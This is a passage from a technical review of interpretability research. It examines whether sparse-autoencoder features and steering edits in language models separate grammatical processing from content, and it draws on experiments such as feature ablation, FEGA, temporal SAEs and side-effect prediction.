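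Ding's method has the reverse limitation. Replacing a whole activation changes everything that differs between the two contexts, so it shows where the information is but not which features encode it. Ding trained a probe that distinguished objects from subjects with 96–99% accuracy, but moving the activations at "the deer" towards the subject side removed more of the residue than moving them in random directions did in only three of seven models. The noun's role is apparently spread over several directions, so there may be no simple feature for it.

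### The answer to the question in larger models

Ding also asked the models comprehension questions. They answered "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" much more often after the garden-path sentence than after the version with a comma. If the wrong answers and the residue had the same source, sentences with a larger residue should have produced more wrong answers. In the ten models that answered the control questions correctly, the correlation across sentences was between −0.30 and 0.15. Measurement noise can't explain such low values. Both measures had reliabilities of at least 0.77, so correcting for noise would raise a correlation of 0.15 to at most about 0.19.

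This supports Hanna and Mueller's result in larger models and without an SAE, but it is only a correlation. Ding did not replace the activations at "the deer" and then ask the question, so it is unknown whether the replacement that removes the residue would also correct the answer.

Ding's results on corrected statements suggest that information about content can reach the answer by a different route from information about grammar. After a text such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", the withdrawn day still influenced the prediction in eight of nine models. In six models, this influence disappeared when Ding blocked all later tokens from attending to the original statement, but not when only the answer was blocked. The information had therefore passed through the tokens in between. In the other three models, including Llama-3.1-70B, the answer depended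 on direct access to the original statement, much as the residue depends on "the deer".

### Whether low overlap means separate processing

The two tasks in Hanna and Mueller's comparison differ in prompt and expected output, as well as in grammar and content. In the next-word task, the prompt ends at "the bill". In the question task, the prompt contains the complete sentence and the question, and the model has to produce "Yes" or "No". Features that respond to the question or promote "Yes" are therefore very unlikely to appear on the next-word list.

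These extra features lower the overlap score but can't fully explain why it is so low. If the two lists contained about 500 distinct features and shared only one, the overlap would be 0.2%. The question list would then have about 320 features, and the overlap could have reached 57% if all 182 next-word features were among them. So the next-word features were almost absent from the question list, although the change of prompt may be the reason.

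The same researchers found much more overlap when the prompt stayed the same. In Pythia, they trained a probe to identify the grammatical relation between the verb and the last noun, then listed the features that influenced the probe most. In layers 3 and 4, this list included 35–45% of the next-word features, which corresponds to an overlap of 21–29% on the measure they used for the comprehension questions. Because both readouts are grammatical, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the prompt and how much to content.

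Even prompts for a single task share few influential features. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) listed the most influential SAE features for each prompt in six tasks on Gemma-2-2B. Features that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up on average only 17.3% of each list. In a task where the model has to choose the right name, ablating the 256 recurring features left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own features made the correct name far less likely. The recurring features seemed to represent the wording of the template, and the features that selected the name varied between prompts.

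Changing one task's features can also affect another task that has different features, as the steering experiments with voice and sentiment showed. In four of Li and Subramani's tasks, ablating the features selected for other tasks removed 26–31% of the model's accuracy, while ablating a task's own features removed at least 55%. Some of the damage to other tasks may come from ablating so many features at once.

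Another way to compare two tasks is to test whether the components behind one are enough to perform the other. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, ran this test on grammatical tasks, such as agreement, and tasks that need reasoning or knowledge, such as naming a capital city. They compared connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks in five models. The median overlap between a grammatical task and one of the others was 0.11, but two grammatical tasks overlapped by only 0.15, so grammatical tasks hardly form a distinct group by this measure. However, the connections for one grammatical task recovered a median of 11% of the model's performance on another, compared with 1–5% between the two kinds of task. This suggests that the two kinds of task are partly separate, although the difference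 is barely visible from overlap alone.

Different components can perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched five Pythia models for the connections behind a copying task, using common words in some searches and rare words in others. The searches found different sets of connections, but each set also worked on the other kind of word. SAEs may have a similar problem. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), an SAE that can use only a few features at a time may represent two nearly identical activations with entirely different features. The same study grouped the words of garden-path sentences by their SAE features, and the groups matched the misleading reading, even though language models can parse such sentences correctly. Information about the correct reading could therefore influence the answer without appearing in any feature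 the researchers compared.

A fairer test would use the same text for both readouts. A researcher could present the full garden-path sentence, ablate a role feature on "the deer" alone, and then measure both the answer to the question and Ding's $L$ in a following sentence. Asking the question in two wordings, such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" and "Was the man hunting the deer?", would show how much overlap to expect when the content is the same. The strongest result would be a double dissociation, in which one edit changes only the grammatical readout and another changes only the answer.

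## How a feature's effects change with context

An SAE feature adds the same direction to the residual stream wherever it is active. Its effect on a readout also depends on the readout's gradient, which changes with the text. The same feature can therefore affect mainly grammar in some prompts and mainly content in others.

### One feature in two sets of prompts

Suppose that a feature has the decoder direction (0.8, 0.6) and an activation of 5 on "teachers". The grammatical readout is the logit of "are" minus that of "is", and the content readout is the logit of "school" minus that of "cinema". Some prompts stop just before a verb, as in "The teachers by the gate", and others stop just before a noun, as in "The teachers walked back to the". With invented gradients for both kinds of prompt, the first-order rule predicts these effects of ablation:

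| Next word | Gradient for grammar | Gradient for content | Effect on grammar | Effect on content | Share on grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | (1, 0) | (0, 0.1) | −4 | −0.3 | 93% |
| Noun | (0.1, 0) | (0, 1) | −0.4 | −3 | 12% |

This feature would look like a grammar feature if tested only on the verb prompts, and like a content feature if tested only on the noun prompts. With equal numbers of both, its average effects are −2.2 and −1.65, and it looks entangled.

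Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70M whose role in subject-verb agreement depends on the prompt. It comes from the attention part of the fifth layer, and the model uses it to produce plural verbs only when other words separate the verb from its subject. A test on "The dogs" alone would therefore suggest that the feature has nothing to do with agreement, even though the model uses it for "The dogs in the park".

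The SAE can also restrict a feature to certain contexts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes feature sharding, in which an SAE splits one direction into several features that have similar decoder directions but are active in different contexts, such as different syntactic roles. Ablating one of these features would show the direction's effect only in the context where that feature is active.

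### Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, the researchers measured how much a feature's effects vary without choosing particular readouts. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), ablates one feature in many contexts and records the change in every output logit. For a context $c$, the change is

$$\Delta^{(c)} = \phi_c\big(\hat{x} - f_i(x)\,v_i\big) - \phi_c(\hat{x})$$

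where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation and $\phi_c$ stands for the rest of the model, which turns an activation into logits. Each $\Delta^{(c)}$ is a vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. Together, the vectors for one feature form a cloud, and FEGA classifies its shape.

If the feature had the same kind of effect everywhere, all the vectors would point the same way, although some might be longer than others. FEGA measures this with the average cosine similarity between the changes in different contexts:

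$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{c \neq c'} \cos\big(\Delta^{(c)}, \Delta^{(c')}\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of contexts. To count as having one consistent direction, a feature needs a score of at least 0.80. In the teachers example, if the two readouts were the only outputs, the effects in verb prompts and noun prompts would have a similarity of 0.21. A large, even mixture of both would score about 0.6 and fail.

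Other tests check for two opposite directions, several distinct directions, or a low-dimensional subspace. If a cloud passes none of them, FEGA may label it diffuse or leave it unclassified.

The researchers applied FEGA to Gemma-2-2B, using three SAEs for the activations after layer 12: a ReLU, a Top-K and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 65,536 features. They distinguish value-like features, which carry the same information in every context, from pointer-like features, which support the same operation on whatever material the context supplies. A feature for Paris might be value-like, and a feature for copying might be pointer-like. The names come from programming, where a variable can hold either a value or a pointer to where a value is stored.

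Five tasks cover this range:

| Task | What the model has to do | Role tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence copying | Repeat the word that followed a random sequence earlier in the prompt | Pointer-like |
| Word Content | Find two trigger words in a list and give the label that the prompt assigned to them | Pointer-like |
| PrOntoQA | Apply an invented rule, such as "Every storpist is a stopin" | Pointer-like |
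| Token Translation | Translate a word after seeing some examples | Mixed |
| RAVEL | Name the country of a city | Value-like |

For four of the five tasks, the researchers kept the features active at the last token in at least 90% of the task's 50,000 examples, and they applied a similar condition to each group of related prompts. For the fifth task, RAVEL, they kept the features that SAEBench's selection procedure picked for swapping one city's country for another's. No feature from the other four tasks appeared in the RAVEL set.

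### Few features have one consistent direction

The table shows the share of features with each shape. The pointer-like column combines the three SAEs and includes Token Translation.

| Shape of the effects | Pointer-like | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, Top-K | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 1.3% | 0.06% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| One axis with both signs, or several distinct directions | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
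| Few dimensions | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Diffuse | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Unclassified | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |
| Number of features | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

Few features in any group changed the logits in a consistent direction. Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features (0.2%) did, so even features that matter for a stable fact seldom have the same effect on the logits in every context. Among the pointer-like features, 3 of 239 (1.3%) did. The 239 include some duplicates, because a feature selected for two tasks counts twice. In the Top-K SAE, for example, four of the five features for sequence copying were also among the nine for Word Content.

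The researchers emphasise that value-like effects lie in a low-dimensional subspace more often than pointer-like effects do. Part of this difference may come from the number of contexts. FEGA requires at least eight contexts, and the largest subspace it tests has eight dimensions. Any eight vectors lie in an eight-dimensional subspace, so a feature with exactly eight contexts can pass this test even if its effects have nothing in common. Low counts seem to be common among the value-like features, since 45% of those originally selected had fewer than eight usable contexts and are missing from the table. The pointer-like features are active in nearly every example, so they should have had close to the maximum of 64 contexts.

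A low consistency score also doesn't rule out a consistent effect on a particular readout. Suppose that ablating a feature always lowers the logit of "are" by 1 and raises that of "is" by 1, and also changes other logits by a vector of length 3 in an unrelated direction each time. The squared length of the shared part is 2 and that of the rest is 9, so the similarity between two contexts is 2 / 11, or about 0.18. FEGA would not find one consistent direction, even though the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" falls by 2 every time. Cho and colleagues found such an effect for features that respond to a single word. Ablating these features lowered the logit of that word in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer and SAE they tested.

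FEGA shows that a feature rarely has one fixed effect on the whole vocabulary. The study did not measure effects on grammar and content separately, so it does not show how often the balance between them changes. Each cloud also comes from a single task, so a feature that affects verbs in one kind of text and topic in another could still look uniform. In an illustration they did not measure, the researchers suggest that removing a feature for France might favour other countries in some prompts, other languages in others, and a small change of syntax in others.

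### A stable function without a stable direction

The pointer-like features clearly contribute to their tasks, even though their effects look irregular. In the Matryoshka SAE, only one of the 20 features for the invented rules had a consistent direction, yet ablating all 20 lowered accuracy from 100% to 17.9%. Ablating random sets with similar activations left it at 92.1% on average. The effect was smaller in the ReLU SAE, where ablating the five features for sequence copying lowered accuracy only to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the random sets.

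A feature that supports a single operation can change different logits in different prompts. For example, the model has to raise the logit of "apple" to copy "apple", but the logit of "car" to copy "car". Ablating a copying feature would lower a different logit in each prompt, so the similarity between the logit changes would be close to zero. But the logit of the correct answer would fall in both prompts, and so would accuracy.

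The same can happen with grammar. The clause-boundary features that Marks and colleagues found carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, whether it is singular or plural. Suppose that ablating such a feature reduces the advantage of the correct verb form by 2:

| Prompt | Change in "are" minus "is" | Change in correct minus incorrect form |
|---|---|---|
| The teachers that the boy likes | −2 | −2 |
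| The teacher that the boys like | +2 | −2 |
| Average | 0 | −2 |

If the readout is "are" minus "is", the feature's average effect is zero, so it appears irrelevant to agreement. If ablating it also moved both texts away from the topic of schools, a researcher might mistake it for a pure content feature. Defining the grammatical readout by the correct verb form in each prompt is therefore better for pointer-like features.

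### Suppressing three content features together

Testing features one at a time can also hide what they do together. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* steered features in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model, alone and in sets. The model's answers to open-ended questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?" kept returning to consciousness, reality and meaning. From a public SAE for layer 20, the researchers chose three features that were more active in these answers than in practical ones. Judging by the texts that activate them most, the features concern the philosophy of mind, an AI's disclaimers about itself, and wonder at the cosmos.

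To suppress a feature, they added a negative multiple of its decoder direction at every token:

$$x' = x + c\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

Activations in the prompts averaged about 1,577 in length, so $c = -500$ subtracts a vector about a third as long. Unlike ablation, this edit also changes activations where the feature is inactive.

Suppressing one feature changed the content of the answers. With $c = -1000$ for the philosophy feature, the share of answers to open-ended questions that used philosophical words fell from 93% to 9%. One answer was about balancing automation with strategic patience. With $c = -500$ for the disclaimer feature, the corresponding share on questions about the model's identity fell from 88.5% to 56.2%, and the wording stayed almost as varied as before. Suppressing a single feature at $c = -500$ left the text intact when the tasks were to give a recipe for tomato soup,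 explain a car engine and give instructions for changing a tyre.

Suppressing all three at −500 damaged the practical texts too. Some kept the layout of a recipe or a list of instructions but had invented codes where the content should be, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". The researchers describe this as a syntactic skeleton without content. They counted such texts with a detector that looks for repeated codes in brackets or the string "Vc." followed by a number:

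| Edit | Texts with placeholders | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three features, $c = -500$ | 7 of 72 | 9.7% | 4.8–18.7% |
| Five other sets of three content features, $c = -500$ | 0 of 360 | 0% | 0–1.1% |
| Philosophy feature alone, $c = -1000$ | 1 of 90 | 1.1% | 0.2–6.0% |
| 50 random directions, $c = -1000$ | 6 of 2,400 | 0.25% | 0.1–0.5% |

All these edits distort the activations by about the same amount. Suppressing each of the other sets of content features made more of the text degenerate than suppressing the original set did, but none of these edits produced placeholders. Suppressing an arbitrary set of three content features is therefore not enough to produce this pattern.

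The pattern was uncommon even with the original three features. Four of the seven flagged texts were recipes, two were tyre instructions and one answered an open-ended question. The engine explanations repeated phrases such as "high-pressure" instead. The detector may miss some empty slots, but it may also be biased towards the original set, because "Vc." appears in one of that set's outputs and is an unlikely placeholder elsewhere.

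It is also uncertain whether the edit separated grammar from content, because the researchers did not measure agreement, tense or any other aspect of grammar. A heading such as "Primary Ingredient" is part of a recipe's layout, which a model could reproduce without being able to form a correct sentence. A direct test would compare correct and incorrect verb forms in ordinary sentences while suppressing the three features.

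### The size of the edit

Suppressing three features at −500 is a larger edit than suppressing one at −500. The three directions are nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities of −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so the length of their sum is

$$\sqrt{3 + 2\,(-0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)} \approx 1.91$$

The joint edit has a length of about 955, almost twice that of a single edit, so it is fairer to compare it with the philosophy feature at −1000. The joint edit produced placeholders in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 1 of 90 for the philosophy feature. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, but this overstates the evidence because all the texts come from the same six prompts.

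The researchers also suppressed the features in pairs. Most recipes and tyre instructions stayed readable, but every pair broke the engine explanation. At this strength, the pairs have lengths of roughly 700 to 790, so the damage could depend on the number of features suppressed or on the size of the edit.

Results from two other models suggest that the size of the edit explains much of the difference between changing one feature and changing three. In Gemma-2-2B-it, amplifying three features at +200 made 58% of the practical texts degenerate. Amplifying one of them at +200 had no such effect, but amplifying it at +400, a slightly larger edit than the joint one, made 39% degenerate. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, suppressing three features made 21% degenerate, and suppressing one feature with an edit of similar size made 12.5% degenerate. Edits of matching size in random directions did much less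 damage, at 1.7% in Gemma and 0% in Llama. The direction of the edit clearly matters, but there is weaker evidence that combining features has an effect beyond that of a larger edit.

The researchers' experiment does not establish their conclusion that Qwen's three features are jointly necessary for filling a text with content. They chose features that are much more active in philosophical answers than in practical ones, so the features probably contribute little to a recipe. Ablating them in a recipe would change little, even if subtracting a large multiple of their directions does a lot of damage. The control sets do not settle the question, because the researchers chose the control features for being active on the practical tasks.

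### What tests of single features can miss

Even so, the study raises the possibility of joint effects that tests of single features would miss. Suppose that a model can fill a content slot as long as at least one of three features is present. Removing any one or two of the features has no effect, but removing all three empties the slot. The three single effects add up to zero, so their sum doesn't predict the joint effect. The best additive model, fitted to all eight combinations of the features, would leave 57% of the variance unexplained. That is close to the 64% that Ma and colleagues found when they combined 16 steering features.

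If grammar did not depend on the three features, removing them together would lower the content readout and leave the grammatical one unchanged. The set would separate content from grammar, even though removing any one feature alone would appear to affect neither. A researcher who ranked features by their individual effects would discard all three.

The opposite mistake is to trust a content label because the feature changes the expected content at one strength. In Gemma-2-2B-it, the steering-grid researchers examined a feature that they had labelled as AI disclaimers and comparisons with humans. They steered it on three open-ended questions, with 36 answers at each strength, and counted the answers that contained a disclaimer and those that used "we" more than "I" in the opening sentences:

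| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers mainly using "we" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 6% |
| −100 | 78% | 86% |
| −200 | 61% | 100% |

When the feature was steered at −200, none of the answers were degenerate, and their wording was almost as varied as in the unsteered text. The feature's label describes content, but suppressing it changed the pronouns more than it reduced the disclaimers. The shift from "I" to "we" is a change in grammar, but it also changes who seems to be speaking. For random directions, the researchers reported only how often the text degenerated, so we can't tell whether the pronoun change is specific to this feature.

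## Attempts to separate grammar from content

If ordinary SAE features often change both grammar and content, researchers can look for better directions, train SAEs differently, or try to predict which features will have side effects. Recent studies have made some progress on each approach. Grammar and content look most clearly separated when researchers only read activations. When researchers changed the model's output, they measured content or general side effects, but never took separate measures of grammar and content under the same edit.

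### Removing averaged directions

If many sentences share a structure but differ in meaning, averaging their activations should cancel most of the meaning and keep the structure. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) tested this on DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, using about 2,000 short English sentences.

For each sentence they computed two averages, which they call centroids. The syntactic centroid $S$ is the average activation of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. For "We must carefully observe the rules", these include "You could neatly arrange the items". The semantic centroid $T$ is the average activation of the sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. To remove the syntactic part of an activation $x$, they subtracted its projection onto $S$:

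$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot S}{\|S\|^2}\,S$$

The result is orthogonal to $S$. The same formula with $T$ removes the semantic part. Unlike ablating an SAE feature, this edit uses a direction chosen for each sentence, so the researcher must already know the sentence's structure or have translations of the sentence.

To see what the edits removed, Acevedo and colleagues compared sets of activations, such as those of the original sentences and those of their English paraphrases. They found each sentence's nearest neighbour in one set, then ranked how close the corresponding neighbour was in the other set. The similarity is $1 - 2\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the average rank divided by the number of sentences. It is 0 for unrelated sets and close to 1 if the nearest neighbours are the same.

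The similarity between sentences and partners with the same structure was above 0.7 in every layer, so a nearest neighbour in one set ranked on average among the closest 15% in the other. Removing the semantic centroids left this syntactic similarity largely intact. Removing the syntactic centroids, however, lowered the similarity between sentences and their paraphrases, especially in the middle layers. This drop was larger than the drop from removing the centroids of unrelated structures, but much smaller than the drop from removing the semantic centroids.

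Acevedo and colleagues suggest that structure carries information that meaning depends on, such as the position of a noun relative to the verb. The part-of-speech labels may also contribute to the asymmetry. They distinguish singular from plural nouns and mark the past tense, so a syntactic centroid contains number and tense, which are also part of a sentence's meaning and are usually preserved in a paraphrase. The syntactic comparison joined the activations of several tokens end to end, while the semantic comparison averaged them, so the two results are not fully comparable.

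### A fall in similarity and a rise in recall

A second test seems to contradict the asymmetry. Acevedo and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's sequence of parts of speech. They also measured semantic recall, which is how often the correct paraphrase was among the three with the highest cosine similarity to the sentence. The table gives the result for the best layer in each case:

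| Centroid removed | Structure identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Semantic | 85% | 66% |
| Syntactic | 10% | 90% |
| Semantic, from an unrelated sentence | 85% | 83% |
| Syntactic, from an unrelated structure | 81% | 85% |

Removing the syntactic centroid raised semantic recall by five percentage points, although it lowered semantic similarity. With about 2,000 sentences, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

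The two measures can disagree because they compare different things. Recall depends on whether a sentence is close to its own paraphrase, while the similarity score depends on how different sentences are arranged relative to one another. Suppose that the researchers edit only the original sentence $x$. Its dot product with a candidate paraphrase $p$ becomes

$$x' \cdot p = x \cdot p - \frac{(x \cdot S)(S \cdot p)}{\|S\|^2}$$

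The edit therefore lowers the score of candidates that share the original sentence's structure. In an invented example with vectors of length 1, the correct paraphrase has a dot product of 0.80 with the sentence, and an unrelated candidate with the same structure has 0.82. The components along $S$ are 0.6 for the sentence, 0.3 for the paraphrase and 0.6 for the unrelated candidate. Removing them lowers the paraphrase's score to 0.62 and the unrelated candidate's to 0.46, so the correct paraphrase ranks first. But the edit removes a different direction from sentences with different structures, which can distort the distances between them and lower the similarity score.

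The choice of layer may also matter. The similarity fell most in the middle layers, whereas the recall figures come from whichever layer was best after each edit. The gain in recall is good evidence that the edit can remove some syntactic information without losing the meaning, but it does not show that the edit leaves all content intact.

All these results describe activations. Acevedo and colleagues did not edit the model while it generated text, so it is unknown whether removing a syntactic centroid would change the verb and leave the topic alone. The centroids also describe a sentence only partially, since together they account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the activations in the middle layers.

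### Slow and fast features

The topic of a text usually stays the same for many tokens, while the part of speech changes from word to word. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to train SAEs that put content and syntax into separate features. Like sparse shift autoencoders, these SAEs learn from pairs of activations, but each pair comes from neighbouring tokens in the same text.

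They divided a dictionary of about 16,000 features into a high-level part, with 20% of the features, and a low-level part with the rest. The training loss has two reconstruction terms:

$$\|x_t - \hat{x}_{\text{high}}\|^2 + \|x_t - \hat{x}_{\text{all}}\|^2$$

The high-level features have to approximate the activation $x_t$ on their own, and the low-level features add whatever they missed. As described so far, this is a Matryoshka SAE with two levels. The new part is a contrastive term, which compares the high-level activations $z_t$ at one token with those at the token before:

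$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)}$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, and $i$ and $j$ run over the texts in a training batch. A matching term makes the comparison in the other direction. The loss is low when neighbouring tokens of one text have similar high-level activations and tokens of different texts do not. With three texts, identical activations everywhere give a loss of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, while activations that are constant within each text and have zero similarity between texts give about 0.55. The loss therefore penalizes features that never change, even though they are perfectly smooth.

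Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and tested them on exam questions, using probes to identify the subject of the question, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Probes on the new SAEs did much better than probes on ordinary ones at identifying subject and question, with little or no loss on part of speech. When the researchers probed the two parts of the dictionary separately, they could identify parts of speech from the low-level features alone. In a standard Matryoshka SAE, nearly all the information of every kind was in the high-level part. The new SAEs were only slightly worse at reconstruction. In Gemma, the new SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75–76% for the others.

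The balance depends on the training setup. These are the changes in probe performance on Pythia when the researchers altered one part of it and let each probe use five features:

| Change to the training | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% high-level features | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| 10% high-level features | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Comparison with a random earlier token | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
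| Similarity to the previous token only, no comparison between texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Enlarging the high-level part helped the probes recognise individual questions, helped much less with identifying each question's subject, and made parts of speech harder to read. This suggests that the high-level features represent whatever stays constant in a passage, of which topic is only one part. A story told in the past tense keeps its tense for pages, so a feature that changes slowly could represent tense, while a single word such as "cinema" can bring in content that lasts for only one token. The features that Bhalla and colleagues found in a dataset of chatbot answers included "transition words and phrases" and "quotes and speech", which describe form at least as much as content.

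There are also reasons to doubt that editing slow features would change only content. The contrastive term affects when features are active but does not directly constrain their decoder vectors, which determine the effect of an edit. The high-level features also have to reconstruct the whole activation, including its syntax, and there are only about 3,200 of them. In the experiments on hedging, dictionaries of up to 4,096 features mixed concepts much more than larger ones did.

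Bhalla and colleagues ran one test on the model's output, in which they steered 30 features and had another language model judge whether the text expressed the intended concept and was coherent. The high-level features gave a better combination of the two than features from other SAEs. This is evidence that they are useful for changing content. But a text can switch from the past to the present tense and remain coherent, so the test can't show whether steering left the grammar unchanged.

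### Training on effects

A more direct approach is to include a feature's effects in the training objective. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues made an early attempt in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024). They trained SAEs on small models of artificial languages with fully known grammars, and found that features correlated with a property of the input did not always affect the model's computation. They therefore added a term to the SAE's loss to encourage features with causal effects, and described the results as preliminary.

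Such a loss term rewards features that have effects, whether or not they are selective. To favour selective features, the loss would also have to penalise effects on other readouts, which researchers would have to choose before training.

### Nearly orthogonal features

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*, avoided that choice by penalising overlap between the features themselves. Their SAE loss adds the squared dot products of the decoder directions to the reconstruction error:

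$$\frac{\|\hat{x} - x\|^2}{\|x\|^2} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} (v_i \cdot v_j)^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ pushes the directions closer to right angles. A dictionary of 65,536 features in a space of 2,304 dimensions cannot be fully orthogonal, so the penalty can only reduce the overlaps. To save computation, the researchers applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen features at each training step. They started from an existing SAE for Gemma-2-2B and fine-tuned it on mathematical word problems. They then fixed the decoder, inserted the SAE into the model and fine-tuned the model to work with it.

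One experiment tested whether a single concept could be changed in isolation, using 12 features for male first names and 30 word problems about men. In each case, it set the feature for the original name to zero and activated the feature for another name at a strength of 200. Replacing each of the 12 names with each of the other 11 in all 30 problems gave 3,960 cases. An ideal edit would change the name and leave the solution intact.

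In the February 2026 version of the study, the new name appeared in 70.9% of answers with the strictest penalty and 60.1% without a penalty. The old name remained in 0.7% of answers for one of the four SAEs and in none for the others. Accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly between SAEs. Swapping animals worked nearly as well without the penalty (90.6%) as with it (93.4%). In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, the share of answers with the new name also rose with the penalty.

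This is an intervention on the output, with a check that something else stayed the same, but it does not compare grammar with content. Every name was male and singular, so a correct answer needed the same pronouns and verb forms before and after the swap. A published example suggests grammar would be worth measuring. When the researchers replaced "Jerry" with a feature for words beginning with "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer, 624. But the opening sentence changed from a main clause about Jerry followed by "so" to a conditional with "if" and "then". The model always chose the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the change. However, swapping in an unrelated feature might have had a similar effect.

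Two features can also be orthogonal to each other without either being orthogonal to a readout's gradient. The directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) are orthogonal, but with the gradients used earlier, (1, 0) for grammar and (0.6, 0.8) for content, both features change both readouts. One unit of the first changes grammar by 0.8 and content by 0.96, and one unit of the second changes them by 0.6 and −0.28. The penalty could still help against absorption, because a "children" feature that includes plurality overlaps with the general "plural" feature. Miller and colleagues did not test this.

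The accuracy figures don't measure how much the penalty worsens reconstruction, because the fine-tuned model could learn to compensate for a worse SAE. One visible drawback is that the SAE used only about two thirds as many features under the strictest penalty as it did without one. In a preliminary trial on Wikipedia text, the model generated factually wrong statements, which Miller and colleagues attribute to the fine-tuning setup in general. The fine-tuning also limits the conclusions, because the features describe an adapted model and not the original Gemma.

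### Screening features before steering

Even if training can't guarantee selective features, it would help to know which ones are likely to have large side effects. Measuring the side effects of every feature takes a lot of compute, so Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict them from statistics that require no steering. Duan took 300 features from existing SAEs in each of four models, steered each feature by adding its decoder direction at the last token, and measured two properties of the result.

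Stability is the average absolute cosine similarity between a feature's effect on the logits in each context and its mean effect. Collateral is the number of features in a later SAE that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the logits. A clean feature has high stability and low collateral.

Duan predicted a feature's side effects from statistics that included how close other decoder directions in the dictionary are to the feature's own, how often the feature is active, which other features are active with it, and how strongly its decoder direction directly affects the logits. For each model, a regression on these statistics predicted side effects better than the frequency or strength of activation alone. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of changed features was 0.56 in GPT-2, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B.

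The best predictor of how many later features a feature changes differed between models. In GPT-2, features in crowded parts of the dictionary changed a larger number of later features, with a correlation of 0.47. In Pythia and Llama, the best single predictor of this number was the feature's direct effect on the logits. The geometry of the dictionary alone predicted it poorly in Pythia, with a correlation of 0.09. Reducing the overlap between features may therefore limit side effects in some dictionaries and do little in others.

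For a practical test, Duan ranked features that the regression had not seen and steered the best and worst of them on new text:

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral, predicted clean | Collateral, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
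| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Both differences were significant in GPT-2, though the difference in collateral was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. Only stability differed significantly in Pythia, and only collateral in Gemma and Llama. The Gemma difference was just 4%. Duan concludes that the procedure carries over between models but no single predictor does. A researcher would therefore have to steer a few hundred features in a new model and fit a new regression before screening the rest.

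Neither measure distinguishes grammar from content. A plural feature that correctly changes both the verb and the number of people described would score worse on collateral than one that changes only the verb. Selecting for stability would also discard pointer-like features, such as those that carry a subject's number across a clause. Screening can shorten the list of candidates, but researchers would still have to measure both readouts for the features that remain.

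### The cross-effect matrix

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects in the text itself. They studied 67 behaviours, such as being concise, showing empathy and explaining in depth, in three chat models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). They steered each behaviour with the difference between average activations on prompts that encourage it and on prompts that suppress it, rather than with an SAE feature.

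For each steered behaviour, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths, with four samples at each. Another language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour $j$ against the steering strength of behaviour $i$. The entry $M_{ij}$ of the cross-effect matrix is the average slope of these lines. Each row contains the effects of steering one behaviour on all 67, as in Mueller and colleagues' smaller effect matrix.

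Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, depending on the model. The median significant effect over the full range of strengths was 0.20–0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix. A researcher who saw two behaviours change together might therefore be seeing a change in how much the model elaborates.

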